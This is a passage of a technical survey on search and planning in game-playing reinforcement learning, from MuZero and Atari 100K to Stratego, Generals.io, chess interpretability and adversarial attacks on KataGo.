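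The value network may also explain part of the benefit. In Breakout, MuZero's normal search beat the policy, but the search that relied on the model and random moves did not.

### What removing a part can't measure

The version of MuZero that used search only in training scored 90.3 per cent when tested without search. The trained policy might still have been planning, because removing the search that the designers wrote doesn't affect any procedure inside the network.

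An ablation also can't divide a score neatly among the parts, because the effect of one part can depend on which others are present. In the results above, using search to produce training targets added 21.8 points when the agent used no other search and 23.6 when search also chose its moves during training. These gains are similar, but they could have differed more. Without a policy prior, a planner can do badly even with an exact model, as breadth-first search shows.

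The choice of tasks also matters. Search helped strongly in only two of the eight tasks in the test, and Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments require little sophisticated reasoning, which would let an agent do well in them without planning.

Removing search from MuZero shows how much MuZero depends on it, but a system designed without search might compensate in another way. Testing this requires comparing different designs, and the most direct comparisons are of how quickly agents learn.

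### Replayed experience instead of a model

A learned model should be most valuable when real experience is scarce, because the agent can practise inside it. The usual test is the Atari 100K benchmark, which gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 111 minutes of play per game, close to the two hours of practice that DQN's human tester had.

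*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), by Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues, introduced the benchmark and a system called SimPLe. SimPLe learned to predict the next screen and trained its policy entirely on predicted play. It outscored two model-free methods, PPO and an improved version of DQN called Rainbow, even when they had twice as much experience. This looked like strong evidence that learned models make agents more sample-efficient.

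van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, thought the result should have been surprising. SimPLe generated about 15 million simulated steps from roughly 100,000 real ones, but Rainbow could also reuse its experience, by replaying it from memory. Suppose an agent has a perfect model of everything it has seen, and uses it only to simulate the moves it made in those situations. The model returns exactly what the replay memory already contains. An imperfect model used in the same way should do no better.

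Rainbow's standard settings were meant for 50 million actions, so van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted a few of them. The agent updated its network after every action instead of every fourth, started learning after 1,600 actions instead of 20,000, and used the real rewards from the next 20 steps in its targets instead of the next 3. The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 actions and was about 25 per cent ahead at 100,000. It did better in 17 of the 26 games and trained on about a fifth as many replayed samples as SimPLe did simulated ones. Much of SimPLe's original advantage had come from comparing it with a model-free method set up for much longer training.

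They also show that training on a model's predictions can make values grow without limit. Suppose a value function has a single weight w, and gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. Both states lead to state 2, and there are no rewards, so the correct weight is 0. The discount factor is 0.99. If the agent keeps updating state 1 and never state 2, the difference between the target and the current value of state 1 is always 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 50 updates w is about 107 times its original size.

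In real play the agent would spend nearly all its time in state 2. The target there is 0.99 × 2w, slightly below the current value of 2w, so w would shrink. The problem arises because the states the agent updates differ from the states the model leads to. van Hasselt and colleagues prove that replaying recorded games evenly avoids this for simple value functions like this one. They don't claim that the problem always occurs with a learned model, and SimPLe was stable enough to learn.

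By their argument, a model still has two promising uses. An agent can plan forward from its present situation to choose a move, which replay can't do because the memory rarely contains that exact situation. It can also plan backward, working out which earlier situations could have led to the present one and updating their values. If the model is wrong, planning backward may change the value of a situation that doesn't exist, which does less harm than giving a wrong value to a real one. Both uses helped in small mazes.

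### EfficientZero and BBF

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues published in 2021, used a model in the first of these ways. It is a variant of MuZero and still searches before each move. Its training adds a loss that penalizes differences between the latent state predicted for the next step and the one computed from the real next screen. EfficientZero was the first agent to reach human-level performance on Atari 100K.

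Some readers took this as a success for model-based learning in general. An answer in the forum discussion *What's the difference between newer Atari-playing AI and the older Deepmind one* described EfficientZero as more sample-efficient than any model-free agent, despite what its writer believed was more research on model-free methods.

That lead lasted about two years. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) introduced BBF in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. BBF is a model-free descendant of DQN that also reached human level after 100,000 actions. They scaled scores so that 1 is the human score and measured performance by the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest.

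| System | Learned model used for planning | Search before each move | Result after 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | yes | no | below the adjusted Rainbow |
| Rainbow, adjusted (2019) | no | no | median about 25% above SimPLe's |
| EfficientZero (2021) | yes | yes | interquartile mean of at least 1 |
| BBF (2023) | no | no | interquartile mean of at least 1 |

These results are averages, and no agent had reached human level in all 26 games with this little experience. Of the two systems that reached human level on average, BBF needed much less computing power. It ran for 10 hours on half a graphics processor, while EfficientZero ran for about 8.5 hours on four graphics processors and some 512 processor cores.

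BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times the standard width, and BBF updates it eight times per action. DQN updated its network once every four actions, so BBF does 32 times as many updates for the same experience. Training this much on so little data makes a network overfit to its early experience. To prevent this, BBF regularly resets the last layers to random weights, moves the others halfway towards random values, and retrains on its replay memory. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor without the other changes, performance collapsed.

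BBF also learns to predict its own future latent states. It counts as model-free because it never uses these predictions to compare moves, but it performed substantially worse when trained without them. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that the loss EfficientZero added is extremely similar to BBF's prediction loss. The two systems also do a comparable amount of training per action, since EfficientZero updates less often but on batches eight times as large.

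EfficientZero, which is model-based, and BBF, which is model-free, both trained heavily on each piece of experience and learned to predict what would happen next. The main difference was that EfficientZero used its predictions to search and BBF did not. BBF's result shows that an agent can learn Atari games about as fast as a person, on average, without planning. Because BBF also learned to predict the future, its result does not show that such learning is unnecessary.

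Schwarzer and colleagues had designed BBF on the same 26 games, so they also tested it on 29 others. These were harder, but on both sets BBF roughly matched a DQN trained on 500 times as much data. *Reinforcement Learning* named BBF the best system on the benchmark as of 2024, and put the larger network first among the changes that mattered. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still builds on BBF and examines whether combining it with several value estimates would help. This suggests BBF remained influential, but doesn't establish which system scored highest in 2025 or 2026.

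### Exchanging training for search

Jones, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), measured how far training can replace search by training many versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player needed only roughly a tenth of the computation for search during play to be just as strong.

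*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses some of the Hex results, reports that the search size was fixed at 64 positions during training and varied only in the test games. The differences in strength along each curve therefore come entirely from search during play.

Trading search for more training saves computation if a program will play enough moves. Suppose training takes T units of computation and choosing a move takes S, so that n moves bring the total to T + nS. With ten times the training and a tenth of the search, the total is 10T + nS/10. The two totals are equal when n = 10T/S. If the original training takes as much computation as choosing a million moves, the heavier training lowers the total after ten million moves. A program that will play only a few games uses less computation with less training and more search.

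The rule describes how training and search can substitute for each other when some of both is used, so it doesn't imply that enough training would make search unnecessary. It also comes from a game where the search had an exact model. With a learned model, more search can make play worse, as it did for the Minipacman agents in new mazes.

### How much planning is enough

In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how far a planner with a learned model could cut its search without losing performance. They used visual control tasks, not games, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place and moving a cube with a robot arm. A typical planner in the study scores 300 possible action sequences with the model, keeps the best, and generates 300 more like them. It does this for 30 rounds, scoring 9,000 sequences for one plan.

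For each combination of model and task, Li and colleagues ran a small search and the full search from the same starting points. They accepted the small search once they estimated at least a 95 per cent chance that its success rate was no more than 2 percentage points below that of the full search, then tested it on new episodes. Across 16 combinations, the accepted searches averaged 30 per cent of the full size, and 14 of them came within 2 points of the full search or beat it. With about 100 test episodes for each combination, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

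The amount of search needed varied from 3.3 to 80 per cent of the full search, so no single reduction suited every case. The INTACT system pairs search with a policy that suggests actions. On the arm-reaching task, it succeeded in 85 per cent of episodes with the full search and in every episode with a thirtieth of that search. A longer search has more chances to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. This may explain why the full search did worse, though Li and colleagues did not establish that.

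On the block-pushing task, INTACT's policy alone succeeded in 83 per cent of episodes, full search without the policy's suggestions in 92 per cent, and the two together in 96 per cent. A search about a quarter the size also reached 96 per cent when it had the policy's suggestions. This smaller search chose different first actions from the full search in all 100 episodes, so the extra search changed the plans without raising the success rate.

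How much search a planner needs also depends on how it judges the outcomes it predicts. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, tested planners on a task in which an agent must go through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. Planners usually score a plan by how close its predicted latent state comes to the goal's. This can be misleading, because a position just across the wall from the goal may look close but be many steps away. Sommer and Schilling replaced this measure with a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining.

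With one of Sommer and Schilling's two learned models, this change raised a standard planner's success rate from 84 to 100 per cent on goals 25 steps away and from 13 to 73 per cent on goals 100 steps away, but the planner still evaluated 9,000 sequences per decision. They then trained a network to improve a plan directly, using the same estimate of the steps remaining. This trained planner evaluated 9 sequences per decision and reached the distant goals in 99 per cent of trials. With the other model, the new estimate did not help the standard planner on distant goals (52 per cent before and 49 after), but the trained planner succeeded in 94 per cent of trials.

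## Games with hidden information: self-play without search, then with it (2019–2026)

The search in AlphaZero and MuZero relies on both players seeing the whole position, which many games don't allow. Poker players hide their cards, and in Stratego, a board game in which each player tries to capture the other's flag, players hide the identities of their pieces.

### Why a bluff has no fixed value

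In a simple card game, two players each put one chip into the pot. The first player gets a high or a low card, with equal probability, and keeps it hidden. The second player holds a middle card that both can see. The first player can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. After a bet, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding one chip. If the second player calls, the higher card wins.

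With a low card, checking always loses one chip. Betting wins one chip if the second player folds and loses two if the second player calls. Whether the second player should call depends on how likely a bet is to mean a high card, which depends on the first player's habits.

| Bets with a high card | Bets with a low card | Chance that a bet means a high card | Best reply | Result of betting with a low card |
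|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | never | 100% | fold | +1 |
| always | one time in three | 75% | either | between −2 and +1 |
| always | always | 50% | call | −2 |
| never | one time in three | 0% | call | −2 |

The second and fourth rows have the same rule for low cards. The bluff does worse in the fourth row only because of what the first player would have done with a high card.

In the second row, the second player loses one chip on average whether they fold or call. If they call two times in three, the first player also loses one chip on average by bluffing, the same as by checking. Neither player can then do better by changing only their own strategy, which is called a *Nash equilibrium*. Playing this way requires randomness, because an opponent can exploit a player who always bluffs or never does.

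A search like AlphaZero's gives each position one value regardless of how the players reached it, but "low card, bet made" has no such value. Dealing the hidden card at random and searching each deal as if both players could see it would not solve this problem. The second player would always call a bet on a low card, so bluffing would appear never to work.

Poker programs such as DeepStack (2017) and Libratus (2018) solved this by reasoning about all the hands a player might hold, given the actions both players could see. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues explain that the computation this approach needs grows with the amount of hidden information (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while in Stratego each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways.

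### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play large video games without a model, and their networks chose actions directly, without search. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players build up an economy and an army. Both games hide most of the map and require decisions within a fraction of a second.

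OpenAI Five trained for ten months on about 45,000 years of play. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. It then won over 99 per cent of about 7,000 public games, though a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then trained in a league that included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. An early version, whose agents had each played up to 200 years of StarCraft, beat two professionals 5–0 each. One of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then won a live rematch. He kept flying a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and it kept sending its whole army back to meet them. A later version, trained for 44 days, ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players on the official servers.

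Self-play is harder to keep stable when players hide information, because each improvement can make an old weakness worth exploiting again. To counter this, OpenAI Five trained partly against its past versions, and AlphaStar used its league. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) call such measures helpful tricks but say they lack a theoretical basis and are hard to tune.

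### DeepNash's regularised self-play

DeepNash, the DeepMind system built by Perolat and colleagues, changes the learning rule instead. They illustrate why with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In ordinary self-play, if the first player favours heads, the second learns to play tails, the first switches to tails too, and the second goes back to heads. This cycle can continue indefinitely, although the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random.

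DeepNash gives each player a reference policy and penalises departures from it:

adjusted reward = r − η log [ π(a) / π_ref(a) ] + (the opponent's penalty)

Here r is the ordinary reward, π(a) is the player's probability of choosing action a, π_ref(a) is the probability under the reference policy, and η sets the size of the penalty. Each player's penalty is added to the other's reward, so one player's gain is still the other's loss. With this adjustment, learning settles at one point instead of cycling. That point then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

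Perolat and colleagues start with a reference of 99.9 per cent heads for both players and set η to 0.2. The first player settles at 89.6 per cent heads and the second at 26.3. Against the second player, the first would gain 0.47 points on average by playing tails and lose 0.47 by playing heads. But the penalty for playing tails more often than the reference is 0.2 × log(0.104/0.001), or 0.93 points, which almost cancels the advantage of tails. A small bonus for playing heads less often than the reference cancels the rest. Repeating the calculation brings both players close to 50 per cent.

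| Stage | First player's heads | Second player's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

The process has been proven to reach an equilibrium in small games like this one, but in Stratego a large network can only approximate it.

DeepNash did not search, because the search methods that worked in poker would have had to estimate far too many possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It also kept no explicit estimate of what those pieces were. Its network took as input the board, the types each piece could still have, and the last 40 moves, and gave a probability for each possible next move. A final step filtered out very unlikely moves and some obvious mistakes.

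In one game, the trained DeepNash network bluffed by chasing an opponent's strong piece with a Scout, one of its weakest pieces, as if the Scout were its strongest. The opponent sent its Spy, the only piece that can capture the strongest piece by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another position, DeepNash passed up a capture that would have revealed one of its own valuable pieces.

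### How good was DeepNash?

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games (84 per cent) on Gravon, a website for Stratego players, and reached third place in the site's rankings. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) reported that percentage as DeepNash's record against human experts.

Sokota and colleagues dispute how strong the opposition was. By then most players had left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit in later games. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, which suggests the best humans were still ahead.

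### How Ataraxos learns and searches

Sokota and colleagues added search in Ataraxos, which they described in *Nature* in 2026. One network learns to arrange the pieces at the start, and another, the move network, learns to choose moves and predict the result. Both learn by self-play without human games. As in DeepNash, a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference, but in Ataraxos the reference is a fixed policy of moving at random. The penalty and the size of the policy updates both start large and shrink during training. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too quickly made the policy predictable and left it with little ability to improve.

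A third network, the *belief network*, learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on data from self-play, where the hidden pieces are known. Given what a player can see, it generates complete arrangements of the hidden pieces, producing likelier ones more often.

Before each move, Ataraxos goes through four steps:

1. It draws possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the belief network. With 20 legal moves, it draws about 50.
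2. It tries each legal move with each arrangement, and the move network plays both sides until 40 moves have passed, for about 1,000 simulated lines in total.
3. It averages the predicted results at the end of the lines that began with each move.
4. It raises the probability of moves with better averages, and picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

Ataraxos simulates lines of play using the true rules of Stratego, which its designers programmed into a fast simulator. It is therefore given a model of how pieces move and fight, and learns only to estimate what is hidden. Unlike MCTS, it doesn't build a tree of moves.

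The fourth step uses this formula:

new probability ∝ [ exp(q) · ρ^α · π^β ]^(1/(α+β))

A move's average result is q, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The move network gives the move probability π, and the reference policy gives it probability ρ. Ataraxos sets α to 0.002 and β to 0.02. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the reference policy gives them equal probabilities, and the search estimates that q is 0.02 higher for the second move, which is one percentage point in the chance of winning. The new probabilities are about 37 and 63 per cent.

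Always playing the move with the highest average result would bring back the problem with bluffing, because the simulated opponent's replies are suited to the network's usual mix of play. If that opponent folds often because bluffs are rare, the search will bluff every time, and a real opponent can learn to call. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term that keeps the search close to the network's policy, Ataraxos became much weaker than the network alone.

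### Results with and without search

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He also earned more for better results. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against it and won 2.

The paper's appendix reports how much the search contributes. The Elo ratings come from games against other programs.

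| Version | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Search with 10 moves of look-ahead and 200 lines | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| Full search with a cruder belief about hidden pieces | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Full search without the term for the network's policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

Search adds 123 Elo points, enough to win about 67 per cent of games under the usual Elo formula. Using the cruder belief, which assumes that the opponent arranges and moves pieces at random, reduces that gain by 70 points, although the ratings are uncertain enough that the true reduction could be much smaller.

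Results were similar in three other games. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with 8 pieces a side, the network played 50 games without search against each of three top players. It won all three series, but only narrowly against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. He then played 50 games against the version with search, which won 31, lost 14 and drew 5. The difference could easily be chance, although Niemeijer had the advantage of having already played the network. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, the network alone beat the previous best program, and search increased its average margin from 0.152 to 0.199 points. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, teams scored higher as more of their members used search.

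These comparisons measure the effect of search better than a comparison with DeepNash would, because DeepNash also differs in its learning rule, network design and network inputs.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Estimated cost of training, at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Search before each move | no | yes |

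Sokota and colleagues made the cost estimates, relying partly on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long training took. They also asked DeepMind for a match between Ataraxos and DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Ataraxos might have won even without search.

### Beating the best Generals.io players without search

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that reached the top of another game without search. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, build up armies, and try to capture each other's general. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory, plus the total size of the opponent's land and army. Both players move simultaneously, every half second.

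An earlier version, which Straka and Schmid described in 2025, learned from human games before playing against itself. Straka recalls in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026) that self-play always led this version to the same aggressive style, which players who knew how to defend could beat. He and Schmid gave it extra rewards for land and army and trained it against a pool of its past versions, and it reached the top 25.

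The 2026 version uses none of this help. It learns with PPO, a *policy-gradient* method that makes moves more likely when they turn out better than the network predicted. The reward depends only on whether it wins or loses, and it always plays against the current version of itself. Early in training, the two generals start close together, because random players on a full-sized map almost never find each other. Training took seven days on four graphics processors, using a new simulator thousands of times faster than the old one.

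The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. The second result is weaker evidence, since an equally strong opponent would do at least that well about 3 times in 100. Straka reports that both players knew they were facing a program. He adds that others have since built on the published code, and that his agent had fallen to second place by the time he wrote.

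The agent has no separate belief network, but its own network may have learned to do part of the same job. Straka and colleagues examined its *attention heads*, components that determine how strongly one part of the input affects the processing of another. One head tended to focus on the area where the enemy general was hiding. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, it focused most strongly on the correct 3 by 3 block of squares on 32 per cent of turns, and on that block or a neighbouring one on 79 per cent. Random guesses would give about 2 and 12 per cent. Straka and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the policy uses the information. Straka thinks an explicit belief model would probably make the agent stronger, but nobody has tested that on this agent.

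### When is search needed?

The Generals.io result shows that a program can beat the best humans without search at a game with hidden information. Straka and colleagues did not try adding search, so the result doesn't show whether it would help. The comparison with Ataraxos isn't controlled, because the games differ and so does the strength of their best human players, which sets the standard for calling a program superhuman.

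The two systems train in similar ways. Straka and colleagues took several techniques from Ataraxos, including averaging the network's weights over many training steps and learning only from the moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions. Most of both systems' strength seems to come from this training. Niemeijer's result against Ataraxos corresponds to a gap of about 300 Elo points, and search accounts for 123 points in the appendix. The difference suggests that the network alone would still have scored about 74 per cent against him. That is only a rough guess, because Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo differences in Stratego don't carry over reliably between opponents, and the network never played him at the full game without search.

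Search made a much bigger difference in Go, where it added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. One possible reason is that an exact sequence of moves can decide a game of Go, while a Stratego player has to act on guesses that further calculation can't confirm. The smaller gain in Stratego may also reflect a limit of this particular search. Sokota and colleagues point out that it makes only one improvement to the policy at each move, so extra computation eventually stops helping.

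The time available for each move also matters. Ataraxos takes 1.26 seconds per move on a powerful graphics processor, which is fast enough for Stratego but longer than two turns of Generals.io. The Generals.io network takes about 0.03 seconds per move on a laptop.

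## What people could read in trained players, and weaknesses they had missed (2021–2026)

One part of the Generals.io network focused on the area where the enemy general was hiding, but Straka and colleagues could not tell whether the policy used that information. The same difficulty affects *probes*, the most common tool for reading a trained network. A probe is a small formula that researchers train to read one fact from a network's internal activity.

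To build a probe, they run the network on many positions and record the *activations*, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They then look for weights w and a constant b such that

c ≈ w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations and c is the fact they want to read, such as how well a chess program would score the position. They test the probe on new positions and measure its success by

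r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Suppose three positions have true scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the probe gives 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Always guessing the average, 2, would give squared errors that add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average has an r² of 0.

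Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe could work out the answer itself from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the network. They also train a second probe on the network's raw input. If a probe on a later layer does much better than the one on the input, the network has probably done some of the computation needed to reach the answer.

The main pitfall is that a network may not use everything a probe can read. A network might calculate whether a queen can be captured and carry the answer forward without any later layer depending on it. A probe for that fact would score close to 1, but erasing the information would not change the network's moves. The probe might also be reading something else that usually accompanies the fact. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change its activity and see whether its moves change.

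### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess from self-play alone, so it is a good test of whether a network develops human concepts without human help. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed its network for the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation function and for 116 other concepts, such as forks and pins. They probed each of the network's 20 main layers at many points during a million training steps, training most of the probes on 100,000 positions from human games.

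A probe could barely predict Stockfish's overall score before training step 16,000. From step 64,000, its r² was above 0.75 in the layers after the tenth. Probes began to predict many other concepts at around step 32,000, and a second training run gave similar results.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts. This comes closer to showing which concepts the network uses, because it relates them to one of the network's outputs.

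| Training step | What had changed |
|---|---|
| about 16,000 | the balance of material begins to predict AlphaZero's value estimate |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | the network quickly comes to favour standard opening moves |
| 32,000 onwards | king safety, threats and mobility also help to predict the value |
| about 128,000 | the implied values of the pieces are close to those in chess books |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw any of these results. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the version from step 64,000 improved on both mainly by evaluating king safety better. That order, material before king safety, roughly matches the table. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures only correlation, so the value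 estimate could still depend on patterns that merely tend to accompany a safe king.

They also explain why a causal test is hard. Suppose a queen can't move because it is shielding its king from attack. Removing the queen to see how the network responds would also put the king in check. Researchers could alter the network's activations instead, but this might put it into a state that no real position produces, and its later calculations might then make no sense.

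One result bears on whether the network looks ahead during its single pass. A probe could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and it became more accurate in later layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network itself looks at least one move ahead instead of leaving this entirely to the search. (Later experiments on Leela, a similar chess network, tested for longer look-ahead by altering its activations.)

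A low score is also hard to interpret. Probes read threats well in the early layers of the trained AlphaZero network but much worse in later ones. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or it may have stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different chess network. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations", but either explanation above could also account for much of the decline.

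### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that researchers think to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players might not have.

Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's search, which, for a given position, produces a preferred line of play and several worse alternatives. They recorded the network's activations z along each line and looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, for which v · z was higher along the preferred line than along the others. Such a list might represent the aim of the preferred line, and they treated it as a candidate concept.

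They then kept only the candidates that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI agent played certain positions better after training on examples of it. It was new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from a sample of human games. For each remaining concept, they found positions whose best moves depended on it and turned them into puzzles.

In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king but is the only way to keep an advantage. Schut and colleagues say it is hard to name the concept behind such a plan without oversimplifying it.

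Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved one set of puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to a second set and solved a third set they had not seen before. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, reported how often each grandmaster found AlphaZero's moves. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the reported totals and percentages.

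| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is a substantial gain for players at this level, but the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. All four received the teaching, so the study had no comparison group to show how much they would have gained just from getting used to this kind of puzzle. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, not whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

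The grandmasters learned from examples, without a description of what the network was doing. They could apply some of AlphaZero's ideas afterwards, but the network's calculations were no easier to follow.

### Pictures of what MuZero imagines

Schut and colleagues could compare good plans with bad ones because AlphaZero's search records both. This is the best argument that planning makes a system easier to inspect. The record lists the moves the program considered, with visit counts and average values, while a policy network alone gives only each move's probability.

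AlphaZero's record is readable partly because the rules of chess determine the position after each move. In MuZero, each future position is only a latent state, whose numbers have no given meaning. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tried to turn those numbers back into pictures. They trained MuZero agents on five games and gave each one a *decoder*, an extra network that draws the board or screen from the latent state. The decoder trained alongside the rest of the system, and errors in its pictures also changed the latent states:

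total loss = MuZero's usual loss + λ × (error in the decoded pictures)

The constant λ sets how much weight the pictures get. For the Atari games, Guei and colleagues also added EfficientZero's loss for predicted latent states. The decoder made little overall difference to how well the agents played.

| Game | Picture decoded from the real situation | Picture after imagined moves |
|---|---|---|
| Go (9 by 9) | stones accurate | good for a few moves, blurry by 20 |
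| Gomoku | mostly accurate, some blurry extra stones | good for a few moves, blurry by 20 |
| Pong | ball blurry | score and ball increasingly blurry |
| Breakout | ball missing | paddle and bricks also blur |
| Ms. Pac-Man | moving figures unclear | Pac-Man and ghosts blur further |

The pictures were better in board games than in Atari games, and better for situations like those the agent had seen recently in training. Guei and colleagues also compared sequences of decoded pictures with the real games. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures stayed close to the real game even when the model had predicted every move from the start. In the Atari games, they stayed close for only about five steps, which was also the number of steps the model was trained to predict.

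The decoder did not draw the ball in Breakout, but the agent's latent state probably contained the ball's position. The agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without keeping track of the ball. The decoder probably left it out because a few missing pixels add little to the picture error. A gap in the picture therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the latent state. The pictures may also make the original MuZero, which had no decoder, look more readable than it is.

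The decoder helped people read MuZero's search. In Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, Guei and colleagues decoded every position in part of a search tree. Only impossible positions came out blurry, such as those with a stone placed on an occupied point or with play continuing after somebody had won. In one line, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and MuZero correctly kept its estimate in Black's favour. On average, its estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end of the game.

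MuZero plays well despite these errors. Guei and colleagues suggest that averaging in the search cancels many of them out, as Silver and colleagues had suggested for AlphaZero. In Guei and colleagues' measurements, averaging made the errors much smaller in Go but had no significant effect in Pong. Very large searches hurt performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, which suggests that the errors did not always cancel out.

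Even a perfect decoder would show only which positions the search considered, not why the value network rated one of them at 0.9 and another at 0.2, or why the policy network made the search skip a third. AlphaZero has the same limitation, although every position in its search is exact.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains much like AlphaZero. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), and many professionals had used it to analyse their games.

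The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo that did not search, and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and at that moment KataGo had fewer points under the scoring rules it was using. Wang and colleagues then allowed KataGo to pass only when its remaining moves were all inside territory it could not lose, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

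They trained another adversary against the protected version of KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. The table shows this adversary's results against KataGo without the added passing rule.

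| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

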